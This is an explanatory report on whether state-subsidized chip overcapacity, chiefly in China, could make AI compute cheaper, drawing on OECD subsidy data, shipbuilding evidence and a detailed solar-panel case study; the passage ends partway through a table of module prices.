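# Could state-subsidized chip overcapacity make AI compute cheap and spread AI capabilities faster?

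## Chips, compute and state subsidies

Compute is the processing work needed to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Running the model applies the finished parameters to a user's request. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Developers do this on AI processors, which are chips built for that arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend line. They can buy the chips or rent them by the hour from a company that runs a data center.

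Several governments, China's above all, pay for more chip factories than private investors would build. State money helped build too many factories for solar panels, steel and display panels, and prices at times collapsed. If the same happened with AI chips, compute might become cheap, and organizations that cannot now afford to train a capable model might start to do so. *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines the narrower question of whether older kinds of chips would follow the path of solar panels and electric vehicles. Analysts who published on that question in the spring of 2024 reached no consensus.

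### From chip design to data center

Compute depends on a long chain of suppliers. In the 1970s and 1980s, the leading chip companies designed, manufactured and tested their own products. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász et al., 2026) dates the shift away from this model to 1987, when the Taiwanese government set up TSMC as a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. About 90% of chip firms are now "fabless", meaning they own no factory, and they earn roughly a third of the industry's revenue.

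Nvidia is one of them. *The Power of Innovation*, a CSIS report by Kennedy (2026), put its share of the world GPU market above 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*. Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, which prints them onto silicon wafers using a process node, or generation of manufacturing. The industry labels nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. Nodes of 28 nanometres and above count as mature, and chips made on them go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Leading AI processors need advanced nodes of 7 nanometres and below. China's largest foundry, SMIC, has about 6% of world production, third behind TSMC and Samsung, and Kennedy places it at least two to three generations behind TSMC.

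A processor also needs memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, so that data arrives fast enough that the processor doesn't sit idle. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate HBM, and the American firm Micron is spending heavily to compete with them. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory on one base. Server makers build the packages into machines, and data center operators supply the building, electricity, cooling and network.

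The scarcest stage of production limits the number of finished processors. Spare foundry capacity doesn't help AI developers while high-bandwidth memory or packaging is short, and extra processors are of little use without the power to run them.

### The hypothesis as a chain

Overcapacity means factory capacity that persistently exceeds what its owners can sell at prices covering their full cost. The argument that subsidies could spread AI capabilities by this route has four links:

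1. Subsidies create overcapacity in chips. This fails if the money goes into research, if demand grows as fast as the factories do, or if the new factories never master the process. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and China now has restricted access to it.
2. Overcapacity makes the chips that AI needs cheaper. A glut in mature-node chips for cars would not do this, however deep the price cuts.
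3. Cheaper chips make compute cheaper. A designer with few rivals can keep a saving on manufacturing for itself, and the price of an hour of compute also has to cover electricity, buildings and networks.
4. Cheaper compute lets more developers train capable models. Here the trouble is that the richest developers can buy more compute too, and so move the frontier further away.

If, for illustration, each of the four links had a 50% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have a one in sixteen chance of holding. Strong evidence for one link, such as a measured subsidy, is therefore only weak support for the final outcome. Even if the chain fails, compute can still get cheaper without subsidies, for example through better chip designs.

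### Forms of subsidy

The simplest subsidy is a grant, which gives a firm cash toward a factory or research project whether or not the firm makes a profit. Tax concessions let a firm keep more of its own money. According to *A New Economic Security Consensus?* (Duchâtel and Sel, 2026), China exempts firms producing at 28 nanometres and below from corporate income tax for up to ten years once they are profitable. It also gives generous deductions for research spending. The United States offers a tax credit worth 35% of the cost of building a chip factory, so a $10 billion plant costs its owner $6.5 billion. The credit covers only projects that begin construction before December 31, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*.

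Subsidies through below-market loans are harder to see. A state bank charges less interest than a commercial lender would for the same risk, and the difference is the subsidy. A $1 billion loan at 3% to a firm that would otherwise pay 6% is a subsidy of $30 million a year.

With state equity, the government buys shares in the company. This is a subsidy only if the government accepts a lower return than a private investor would demand. A state fund that tolerates years of losses supplies capital that the firm could not have raised elsewhere, but outsiders cannot easily estimate the size of the subsidy.

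The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the trade body of American chipmakers and so an interested party, lists free or discounted land and reduced utility rates among China's other subsidies. It also complains that Chinese government funds sustain chip firms that have not shown they are profitable or viable. This matters for overcapacity because a surplus lasts longer when loss-making producers stay open.

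### The main programs

China's best-known instrument is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a series of state investment funds usually called the "Big Fund". It raised 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) in 2014, 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) in 2019 and 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The finance ministry holds the largest stake in the 2024 round, alongside state banks and investment firms linked to local governments. The three rounds total about 687 billion yuan (about $96 billion), but this money is for buying shares over many years and is not given away.

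The 2014 round invested in 23 companies, including SMIC and YMTC, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). The 2019 round's largest single investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC. Together, the two rounds hold about 23% of YMTC, which makes NAND, the memory that stores data without power. The 2019 round also directly holds almost 9% of CXMT, which makes DRAM, or working memory. The 2024 round has shifted from mature factories toward packaging, equipment and AI chips. In June 2026 the Big Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder, according to Cao's *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (2026).

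No complete public total exists for subsidies because provinces and cities also add their own money. In January 2026, for example, Shanghai's industry funds planned to invest 4.71 billion yuan ($677 million) in 17 smaller funds, four of them for chips, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). A month earlier, the central government had launched a national venture fund with 100 billion yuan of its own capital, hoping to draw in 1 trillion yuan for strategic industries including semiconductors, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). That fund can invest only in young companies and at most 50 million yuan at a time, a small fraction of what a chip factory costs.

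The main American program is the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counts $31.5 billion in direct funding for 49 projects at 24 companies, of which the Commerce Department had paid $13.1 billion. Like the Chinese state, the department now also considers taking shares in the companies it subsidizes. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent for another $874 million in research funding to seven companies and made an equity stake a condition of every award, according to Global Trade Alert's *CHIPS Act funding for seven compute supply chain companies* (2026).

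For comparison across countries, Kennedy used a chart by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association that covers direct support to the whole chip supply chain. Tom's Hardware gives the totals:

| Government | Support for chips, 2014–2023 (USD billion) |
|---|---|
| China | 142 |
| South Korea | 55 |
| European Union | 47 |
| United States | 39 |
| Japan | 17.5 |
| Taiwan | 16 |

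The table's period ends before most CHIPS Act payments and before the Big Fund's 2024 round, so it is already out of date for the two largest rivals, the United States and China. Duchâtel and Sel report estimates of €87 billion to €140 billion for Chinese government spending between 2014 and 2024. They put total American support at close to €100 billion once tax credits are included, which is in the same range. The European Commission is revising its own 2022 Chips Act, and Duchâtel and Sel urge it to rely more on tax breaks.

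### What the OECD measured

Government announcements mix grants, loans and hoped-for private investment, and many governments do not report their subsidies at all. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require members to notify their subsidies, but the share that made no notification rose from 23% in 1995 to 70% in 2025. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich market economies, therefore estimates what firms receive. Its MAGIC database, which the OECD (2026) opened to the public in June, covers grants, tax concessions and below-market borrowing for 525 of the world's largest industrial firms in 15 sectors between 2005 and 2024.

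Support totaled $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3% of the firms' revenue. Over the whole period, Chinese firms received on average three to eight times as much support relative to revenue as firms in OECD countries, depending on the region they are compared with. Their average in 2024 was 3.1% of revenue, according to *OECD reports Chinese firms enjoy far more industrial subsidies* (2026), a bulletin from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

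Semiconductors were among the five most subsidized sectors. The OECD found that chip subsidies averaged just over 2% of revenue worldwide but reached nearly 10% for Chinese chip firms in 2021 and 2022. This comparison probably exaggerates the usual gap, because it sets two high years against a long average. Measuring subsidies as a share of revenue can also hide their size. In 2024 chip companies received more subsidy than the year before, but the ratio fell slightly because their sales rose by 30%. Similarly, a very large company can receive more money than any of its rivals and still look lightly subsidized.

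Subsidies worth 2% of revenue could still help flood a market, because firms pay for factories out of their investment budgets. The OECD's *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (2025) points out that subsidies are larger relative to what firms invest. If a chipmaker invests 30% of its revenue and receives subsidies worth 10% of revenue, the state is covering a third of its investment, which could easily decide whether it builds the next factory.

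The OECD's most contested estimate is that subsidies explain about 22% of the global market share that growing firms gained between 2005 and 2023, and almost 60% for Chinese firms. It found no significant accompanying gains in productivity or profitability.

The database does not yet count state equity, which is a large omission for chips because the Big Fund supplies its money in that form. OECD researchers are working to add it, and they call their current figures for Chinese firms conservative.

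### The Chinese replies

Zhu He and Guo Kai, economists at the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a Chinese think tank, disputed the OECD's findings in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. Their sharpest criticism is of how the OECD measures cheap loans, which by their account made up 1.6 percentage points of the subsidies, worth 2.4% of revenue, that it attributed to Chinese firms. The OECD estimates a market rate for each firm by adding a risk premium to China's benchmark, the loan prime rate. Zhu and Guo argue that this benchmark is closer to an average than to a floor, since 48.8% of loans carried a lower rate in March 2026. The OECD's method would therefore count a safe borrower paying a below-average rate as subsidized. Excluding loans, they say, Chinese firms received no more in subsidies than manufacturers elsewhere.

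The objection is strong, but state banks make most corporate loans in China, so their loans could still be below market rates even if half the country's borrowers get them. The objection also matters less for chips than for steel. The OECD itself finds that below-market borrowing is not very large in technology sectors, which raise more of their money by selling shares.

Zhu and Guo also examined the annual reports of more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies. Reported government subsidies peaked in 2022 and had fallen 22.6% by 2025, and about two-thirds went to older industries. At SMIC, they fell from nearly 5% of revenue in 2018 to 2.3% in 2025. Zhu and Guo conclude that the newer industries grew on profits and equity, which they describe as market-based financing. That may be right for much of the economy, but some of the largest shareholders in chips are state funds, and Zhu and Guo don't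 account for this state equity investment, which the OECD has yet to measure. Their data also show that 16 listed solar companies lost 35.5 billion yuan in 2025 while receiving 4.9 billion yuan in subsidies, so an industry can evidently stay in glut even when its reported subsidies are modest.

Research from outside China partly supports the Chinese position. Goldberg and colleagues estimated chip subsidies by searching policy announcements with a computer and by using an economic model to infer hidden support from unexplained differences in production cost. Neither method showed China to be an outlier once they adjusted for the size of its market. However, the announcements leave out most of the Chinese government's financial support, much of it local, and the model's data end in 2019. Chip subsidies have since risen considerably relative to revenue in most regions, according to the OECD's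 *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies*, and Chinese firms still receive more than others.

China's commerce ministry rejected the charge of overcapacity in a July 2026 paper, available in English from Xinhua as *China's Position on the So-called Excess Capacity Issue* (2026). The ministry argues that subsidies do not necessarily lead to excess capacity, and points out that WTO agreements do not define the term. It counters that the United States and the European Union also subsidize industry, citing $750 billion in planned subsidies under the US Inflation Reduction Act and €1.44 trillion in the EU. Its main statistic is capacity utilization, the share of potential output that factories actually produce, which was 74.4% for Chinese industry in 2025, compared with 75.7% for American manufacturing.

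The two figures are close, but the ministry's most specific figure that covers chips is an average of 76.9% for makers of computers, communication equipment and other electronics. That category is too broad to show whether one kind of chip is in surplus. Utilization also doesn't measure price, which is what matters to anyone hoping to buy cheap compute. A factory can run close to full capacity and still sell every unit for less than it cost to make.

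## How subsidies create overcapacity and lower prices

A factory can lose money for years and still be worth running, because its owner has already paid for the building and machines. Overcapacity therefore shrinks slowly. Subsidies make the problem worse by adding factories that the market would not have built and then helping them stay open.

### From subsidy to surplus

Suppose a chip factory costs $5 billion, lasts ten years and can process 500,000 wafers a year. Leaving out interest, construction adds $1,000 to the cost of each wafer. If materials, power and labor add another $1,500, the full cost is $2,500, and private investors will build only if they expect a higher price. If the state pays 40% of the construction bill, the owner's full cost drops to $2,100 per wafer, and a factory that would have lost money at an expected price of $2,200 becomes worth building.

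Many investors make this calculation at once, without knowing how much the others will build. Chinese provinces add to the rush by backing the same industries. For example, sixteen of them named shipbuilding a pillar or strategic industry in their plans for 2011 to 2015.

Once the factory exists, the construction money is a sunk cost, which the owner cannot get back by closing. The decision to keep producing depends on the cash cost, which is the cost of making one more wafer in an existing plant, in this case $1,500. At a price of $2,000, even the subsidized owner fails to recover the full cost. But each wafer still brings in $500 more than its cash cost, or $250 million a year in total, and the owner would lose all of that by closing. Production makes sense until the price falls to slightly above $1,500, since closing would also save overheads such as insurance. Between roughly that price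 and $2,100, nobody has a reason to build or close a factory, so a glut can last until demand catches up or the machines wear out.

Bankruptcy doesn't necessarily remove the excess capacity, because a new owner who buys the plant cheaply has the same cash cost and the same reason to run it. Subsidies for operating costs, such as cheap electricity, lower the cash cost itself.

Shipbuilding offers unusually detailed evidence. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) models how shipyards decide to enter, invest, produce and leave, using firm-level data from 1998 to 2014. Governments do not publish most shipbuilding subsidies, so the paper infers China's from changes in its yards' costs. It estimates that they totaled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) from 2006 to 2013, of which 431 billion helped new firms enter, for example through cheap land. The support raised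 investment by 140% and entry by 120%. Many of the new yards were small and inefficient, and idle capacity spread when ship prices plunged after the financial crisis. Chinese yards' extra lifetime profits came to only 18% of what the state had spent.

Barwick and colleagues roughly estimate that the larger world fleet cut freight rates by 6%, which benefited customers further along the chain. That is a modest return on about $11 billion a year in subsidies, and it suggests that plentiful, cheap equipment may not make the service it provides equally cheap.

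Evidence from other industries is less clear on whether subsidies increase investment. The OECD's *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025) used data on 482 large manufacturers in 14 sectors and found no significant link between total subsidies and investment relative to a firm's existing plant and equipment. It found some evidence that subsidies raise investment in absolute terms, but the effect was small. These results may differ from those for shipbuilding because the OECD's data cover only the largest firms, while most of the shipbuilding money went to newcomers. This explanation fits chips less well, since much of the Big Fund's money went to established companies such as SMIC. However, that money was state equity, which the OECD's data do not cover.

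### Blocked exits

Without state help, some owners would eventually run out of cash and the least efficient plants would close. Local governments have good reason to prevent this, because a city that lets its factory fail bears the job losses, while the recovery in prices benefits producers everywhere. *Beyond overcapacity*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes local governments supporting struggling chip companies to keep a complete supply chain, rather than letting stronger firms absorb them.

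Mergers don't always remove capacity either. MERICS gives the example of Shaoxing, where officials moved the city's textile dyeing and printing firms into one industrial zone and consolidated them. The city then expected its share of the national market to rise from 30% to 40%.

State banks can keep a loss-making firm open by renewing its loans. According to the OECD, below-market borrowing in the steel industry peaked relative to revenue in 2015, the year steel prices hit a record low. Steelmakers thus received the most support from cheap credit, relative to their revenue, when closures would have done the most to end the glut.

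About 30% of Chinese industrial companies lost money in 2025, or 35% if private companies are excluded, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). The commission, which advises the US Congress, says bank loans, local subsidies and political connections keep many of the unprofitable state-owned companies in business. The loss figures alone cannot prove this, since China's long property slump has also weakened demand. But in February 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) urged China to cut its industrial policy by about half and let failing firms go bankrupt.

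Ending subsidies for new factories would not quickly remove the old ones. Xu (2025) explains in *How is innovation competition exacerbating global overcapacity?* that China's overcapacity has outlasted many of its direct subsidies because governments competing over strategic technologies build capacity ahead of demand, then protect the weakest producers when prices fall. Europe has also kept unviable steel, coal and shipbuilding firms alive.

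### Learning and squeezed margins

Prices can fall during a glut partly because producers get better at their work. They waste less material, run machines faster and redesign the product to use fewer parts. Engineers have long described this with a learning curve:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b

Cost means the cost of one unit, and cumulative output is the total number of units the industry has made. The constant *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* sets how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate. The learning rate equals 1 − 2^−b, so if *b* is 0.32, it is 20%.

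The rest of the price decline comes from lower producer margins. When too many factories compete for orders, the price drops from above full cost to below it, and can fall as low as cash cost. This part of the decline reverses once capacity closes or demand catches up.

Suppose an industry with a 20% learning rate doubles its cumulative output three times. Unit cost falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51% of where it began. Suppose also that the price starts at 125% of cost, drops to 85% in the glut and later returns to 125%:

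| Stage | Unit cost | Price as a share of cost | Price | Fall from the starting price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the glut | 100 | 125% | 125 | – |
| During the glut | 51 | 85% | 44 | 65% |
| After the glut | 51 | 125% | 64 | 49% |

Part of the 65% fall in price is temporary. When margins recover, the price rises by almost half, even though producers have lost none of their know-how. A brief glut can still help buyers of durable equipment, because machines bought at low prices keep working after prices recover.

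Subsidies can also add to the lasting part of the fall, since factories that produce more double their cumulative output sooner. How much they add depends on whether firms learn from each other. Barwick and colleagues found no evidence of industry-wide learning in shipbuilding. If each firm learns only from its own output, many new firms may even slow the fall in costs. Eight firms that have each made 100,000 units are three doublings behind a single firm that has made 800,000. If costs fall 20% with each doubling, the eight firms' costs would be almost twice as high.

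The curve also describes past data and does not prove that output causes costs to fall. Research and cheaper materials often arrive over the same years and may explain part of the decline. A government that subsidizes three doublings therefore cannot count on the full 49% cost reduction.

### What the market-share estimate shows

The OECD estimates that subsidies explain about 22% of growing firms' market share gains and almost 60% of Chinese firms' gains. The calculation is fairly simple. For each firm, the OECD took subsidies as a share of revenue and subtracted the sector average. It multiplied the difference by the estimated effect of subsidies on market share, then divided the result by the actual change in market share.

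Suppose a firm receives subsidies worth 3% of its revenue in a sector where the average is 1%. The OECD's estimates imply that each extra percentage point adds between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to a firm's share of the world market. At 0.1, the firm's two extra points of subsidy would add 0.2 points to its share. If its share rose by 0.5 points, subsidies would explain 40% of the gain. Results for single firms vary too much to be very informative, so the OECD reports them for groups.

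Governments may favor firms that are already growing, so the OECD used two statistical methods to account for this. Both pointed to a positive effect, so the estimate is more than a correlation. The figure is higher for Chinese firms because they received larger subsidies. The OECD found no evidence that a given subsidy works better in China.

But the OECD study did not test whether subsidies lower prices or create excess capacity. The OECD infers that subsidized firms probably charged less because they gained market share without becoming significantly more productive or profitable. That is plausible, but productivity is hard to measure, and the study's productivity results changed with the method used. Protection from foreign competitors could also explain some of the gains, since Chinese firms grew mainly at home in most sectors, though not in semiconductors. The headline figures are averages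 across many industries, with no separate figure for chips.

The OECD's estimate leaves about 40% of the Chinese gains not explained by subsidies, although China's commerce ministry complained that the OECD credited subsidies alone and ignored Chinese firms' scale, efficiency and technology, the South China Morning Post reported. The ministry's point about scale is stronger, because a subsidy that helps a firm grow can lower its real costs, and those savings would outlast the subsidy.

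### How to recognize overcapacity

Economists have no agreed test for overcapacity. In March 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) began investigating "structural excess capacity" in 16 economies. According to the IELP Blog's *The Section 301 Excess Capacity Investigation Needs Less Madness, More Method* (2026), USTR relied mainly on whether an economy showed any of three signs: low capacity utilization, a trade surplus, or certain government policies. Almost any economy could meet this standard. USTR included Japan even though it imports more goods than it exports, according to Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is “Structural Excess Capacity”?*

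A trade surplus is a particularly poor guide to overcapacity in chips. Taiwan's output of advanced processors far exceeds what it could use itself, yet the rest of the world is short of them.

Low capacity utilization can occur without overcapacity, because demand may have dipped in a recession and firms normally keep some capacity spare. Brookings' *How the US should address Chinese overcapacity* cites a common rule of thumb that 80% utilization is normal. By that standard, all three of the largest economies had overcapacity in late 2024. Xu puts utilization at that time at just under 80% in the United States, about 78% in the European Union and about 76% in China.

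Firms may also build capacity early for a market they expect to grow. In 2023, Chinese factories could make 13 gigawatts of electrolyzers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, but made 1.8 gigawatts, about 14% of capacity. Utilization was about as low in the United States and Europe, and MERICS considered it too early to say whether China had overinvested.

Rhodium Group's *Overcapacity at the Gate* points out that China's factories can have high utilization rates and still make more than the domestic market buys, because producers sell the surplus abroad. China's electric car plants have high utilization rates, yet the carmakers are in a price war and many earn little or nothing.

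It is safer to judge overcapacity by several signs together. In 2024 Jay Shambaugh, then a senior US Treasury official, proposed three, which the OECD summarizes: capacity growing faster than even the most ambitious forecasts of demand, widespread loss-making and inefficient firms while investment and output keep rising, and low or sharply falling utilization. Losses combined with rising investment are the strongest sign, because investors spending their own money would normally stop.

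### Conditions for a lasting collapse

Subsidies and surplus factories don't guarantee that a product will become cheap and stay cheap. That is much more likely under five conditions:

- The product is standard. Buyers of interchangeable goods switch to whoever charges least, so one desperate seller can pull down the whole market. The OECD puts batteries and solar panels in this group and contrasts them with aircraft and advanced semiconductors, for which a lower price wins fewer customers.
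- Newcomers can buy the technology. If equipment suppliers sell complete production lines, money is enough to enter the industry. If the crucial knowledge sits inside a few firms, subsidies may pay for factories that produce little of use.
- No one can block the inputs. An industry that depends on foreign machines or materials cannot flood a market if other governments stop the supply. American export controls restrict China's access to the technology for advanced chips but not for older ones, so MERICS expects that China might overproduce the chips it can make while running short of those it cannot.
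- Demand grows more slowly than capacity. If both start in balance, and capacity then grows by 30% a year and demand by 20%, more than a fifth of capacity is surplus after three years. If demand grows by 40% instead, the same factories cannot fill their orders.
- Export markets stay open. On November 25, 2026, USTR (2026) ruled that the practices of 14 economies were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. They now face a 15 to 20% rise in duties, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The list includes Taiwan and South Korea as well as China. Tariffs do not remove a surplus, but they push it toward countries that remain open, where prices fall further, while buyers behind the tariff pay more.

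## Solar panels and two decades of falling prices

A solar panel, or module, starts as polysilicon, an extremely pure form of silicon that chipmakers also use. Factories melt it into ingots, slice the ingots into wafers, make the wafers into cells and assemble the cells into modules. The industry quotes module prices per watt of output in full sunlight. The world average price fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019 (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, *Ray of Hope?*, 2025) and has dropped further since.

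### Two booms and two gluts

Germany created much of the early demand. Its Renewable Energy Act of 2000 obliged grid companies to buy solar electricity for twenty years at a fixed price far above that of ordinary power. Other European countries copied this arrangement, known as a feed-in tariff. Building owners could earn a safe return on panels that would otherwise have been unprofitable, so manufacturers could count on sales.

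*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) puts the cost of making a typical module in 2001 at $4.08 per watt, in 2015 dollars. At that time solar companies mostly used silicon wafers that chipmakers had rejected. Around 2006 the solar industry began to need more polysilicon than the chip industry did, and between 2005 and 2008 a shortage raised polysilicon prices sharply.

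Chinese local governments paid for much of the factory boom that followed. Nahm (2023) attributes the export industry's growth mainly to their investments, and later to cheap state bank loans they arranged. Chinese solar firms' output grew 76% a year between 2004 and 2013, roughly 160-fold in total. China's share of world cell production rose from 14% in 2006 to 60% in 2013, while the world market grew eighteen-fold, according to ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020).

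After the financial crisis, European governments cut their solar subsidies while new Chinese factories were still opening, which caused the glut of 2011 to 2013. By 2012 a typical module cost $1.08 per watt to make, about a quarter of the 2001 figure. The United States and the European Union raised tariffs on Chinese panels, and the Chinese government began to subsidize installation at home to replace the lost foreign demand.

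Prices have also risen at times. In 2021 a shortage of one input, polysilicon, was enough to make solar modules expensive. Demand for polysilicon again exceeded supply, and its price more than tripled within the year. During the shortage, PV Tech's *PV Price Watch* reported Chinese module quotes of 2 yuan per watt or more and warned that large projects might stall.

High polysilicon prices attracted investors, and another wave of factories opened. By 2023, China could make about 1,000 gigawatts of modules a year, roughly five times as much as the rest of the world combined, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Low-Cost Tsunami' Self-Inflicted?*, which relays a report in The Economist. China installed 217 gigawatts that year, about as much as all other countries together, so its factories could have supplied the whole world more than twice over.

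In November 2023, export prices hit a record low of 13 to 14 cents per watt, depending on the type of cell, and factories were running at around 60% of capacity, according to pv magazine's *China module prices hit record lows, operating rates estimated around 60%* (2023). Prices fell below 10 cents in mid-2024. By February 2025 they were 8.4 cents, according to pv magazine's *Global module prices stable-to-soft amid mixed sentiments* (2025).

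### What made panels cheaper to produce

Kavlak and colleagues worked out how much each engineering improvement contributed to lower module costs. They start from an equation that, in simplified form, is:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) ÷ (watts per wafer × yield)

The three costs are per wafer. Yield is the share of output free of defects. Watts per wafer depend on the wafer's area and on efficiency, the share of sunlight that becomes electricity. Plant costs include labor, electricity, maintenance and wear on machines. Per wafer, they are proportional to (plant size)^−0.27, so doubling a plant's size cuts them by 17%.

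Many of these variables changed at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. To estimate a variable's contribution, one can take the logarithm of its change and multiply it by the average size of the costs it affects. Between 2001 and 2012, for example, the typical factory's output rose about 41-fold, to 3.35 million modules a year. The natural logarithm of 41 is about 3.72. Multiplying this by 0.27, and then by average plant costs of $1.08 per watt, gives a saving of about $1.08 per watt. Larger factories account for 36% of the $3.00 fall in module costs over those years.

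| Cause of lower module costs | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% |

Kavlak and colleagues then sorted these improvements by the kind of activity behind them. Over the whole period, research and development accounted for 59% of the cost decline and economies of scale for 22%. Learning by doing, meaning small improvements from repeating routine production, accounted for only 7%. Module costs have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity since the 1970s, but this learning rate is evidently due much more to research and bigger factories than to practice.

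They also estimate that policies to expand the solar market, such as feed-in tariffs, produced about 60% of the decline. This figure is rough, since it assumes that companies did half of the research and did it because the market was growing. If private research had no effect on costs, the share would drop to about a third.

The analysis covers costs and ends in 2012, so it leaves out the squeeze on producers' margins and the recent glut. It also does not show the 2005–2008 polysilicon shortage, which began and ended between two of its data points, and it does not separate German subsidies for buyers from Chinese subsidies for factories.

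### Which Chinese subsidies worked

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations and found 78 city policies that subsidized the solar industry. Some subsidized production. In 2018, for instance, Hefei offered to cover 12% of the cost of a new production line. Others rewarded innovation. Guilin, for example, paid 10,000 yuan to firms with a certified research center. The most common kind, demand subsidies, supported the installation of panels.

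By 2020, 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted at least one such policy. The paper uses data on 1,718 manufacturers to compare each group of subsidizing cities with a weighted mix of cities that never subsidized solar. It chooses the weights so that both followed similar trends before the subsidies began, because the subsidizing cities may already have had promising solar firms, which would skew a simple comparison.

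After a city introduced any kind of solar subsidy, patents by its solar firms rose by about 64%, from 13.1 to 21.5 a year in an average city. Production subsidies raised patents by about 139%, and packages that also subsidized innovation raised them by about 189%. Both approaches also increased the number of firms and their revenue, production capacity and exports. The effects grew over time and lasted at least 13 years. Demand subsidies had no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes.

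This result is still compatible with the importance that Kavlak and colleagues give to market growth. A city that pays residents to install panels helps manufacturers all over China, and a comparison between cities cannot detect a benefit that all the cities share.

Newer results from *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) show that solar patents, revenue and exports also rose in cities next to those with production subsidies. This suggests that the subsidies did not merely move factories from one city to another. Neighboring cities gained more from shared knowledge than they lost in business to the subsidized cities.

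To estimate the national effect, the researchers built an economic model of Chinese cities and removed the subsidies from it. Without the subsidies, Chinese solar prices would have fallen only half as much. The subsidies also account for 45% of the growth in innovation and 38% of the growth in revenue. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or about twice that when the model includes the value of lower carbon emissions. Chinese shipbuilding subsidies returned far less. One likely reason is that solar firms learned from each other, which shipyards apparently did not.

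In the model, innovation subsidies give the best value for money. The evidence for this is less direct, because no city offered them without production subsidies. The model also assumes that each firm has some control over its price and charges more than its cash cost, so it doesn't describe a glut in which producers sell identical panels at a loss. The finding that subsidies caused half of the price decline is best read as applying to the lasting part of the decline, up to 2020.

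### Bankruptcies and losses

The first glut ruined some of the industry's best-known companies. Solyndra, an American manufacturer with more than $500 million in federally guaranteed loans, went bankrupt in 2011. Q-Cells, a German company that had been the world's largest cell maker, filed for insolvency in 2012. The Korean group Hanwha bought the business and kept its name and at least some of its factories. Japan's producers mostly scaled back rather than failing. Sharp lost the lead in world cell production that it had held in the early 2000s, and Panasonic announced in 2021 that it would stop making its own panels.

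Subsidies did not save every Chinese firm either. The main subsidiary of Suntech, a panel maker that had grown with support from the city of Wuxi, went bankrupt in 2013. Jenny Chase of the research firm BloombergNEF told Shi, a writer for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, that hundreds of Chinese companies tried to make polysilicon between 2006 and 2012 and the vast majority failed. A few, including Tongwei and Daqo, mastered the process and became leading suppliers.

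These survivors and the large Chinese panel makers are now also in trouble. Asia Business Daily reports that the industry's sales revenue fell 5.6% in 2023 even though exports surged. Longi, one of the largest manufacturers, cut about 5% of its workforce in March 2024, and a smaller firm, Lingda, canceled a $1.3 billion cell factory. By 2025 the listed solar companies in Zhu and Guo's data were making heavy losses.

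Government support has delayed closures. The Economist put local support, including free land and electricity, at about 35% of solar companies' costs and as much as 65% in some cases. It also reported that many local governments were nearing their borrowing limits. According to the OECD, subsidies to solar manufacturers fell in 2024, but sales fell faster, so subsidies rose as a share of revenue.

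Sorensen writes in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* that China is on track to meet its projected domestic demand for solar panels five to eight times over. The figure must refer to factory capacity, since many factories are partly idle.

### Beijing's campaign against price wars

Chinese officials use the term *neijuan*, or "involution," for destructive competition in which firms work harder and cut prices further, but none gets ahead. In solar, the campaign against it has tried to remove surplus factories and stop companies from selling below cost.

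In late 2025 several leading polysilicon producers set up a joint company to absorb excess capacity. It had been registered by mid-December, according to pv magazine India's *China module market watches 2026 export rebate signals* (2025). Later that month, nine module makers confirmed price increases, generally to 0.70 yuan per watt or more, according to another edition of PV Tech's *PV Price Watch*.

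Export prices then jumped. By January 20 they had risen more than 30% since mid-December, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). TOPCon is now the mainstream type of cell. The table gives prices for TOPCon modules at Chinese ports, before shipping and import duties:

| Date | Price per watt | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
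| November 2023 | $0.140 | – |
| February 2025 | $0.084 | −40% |
| December 2025 | $0.088 | +5% |
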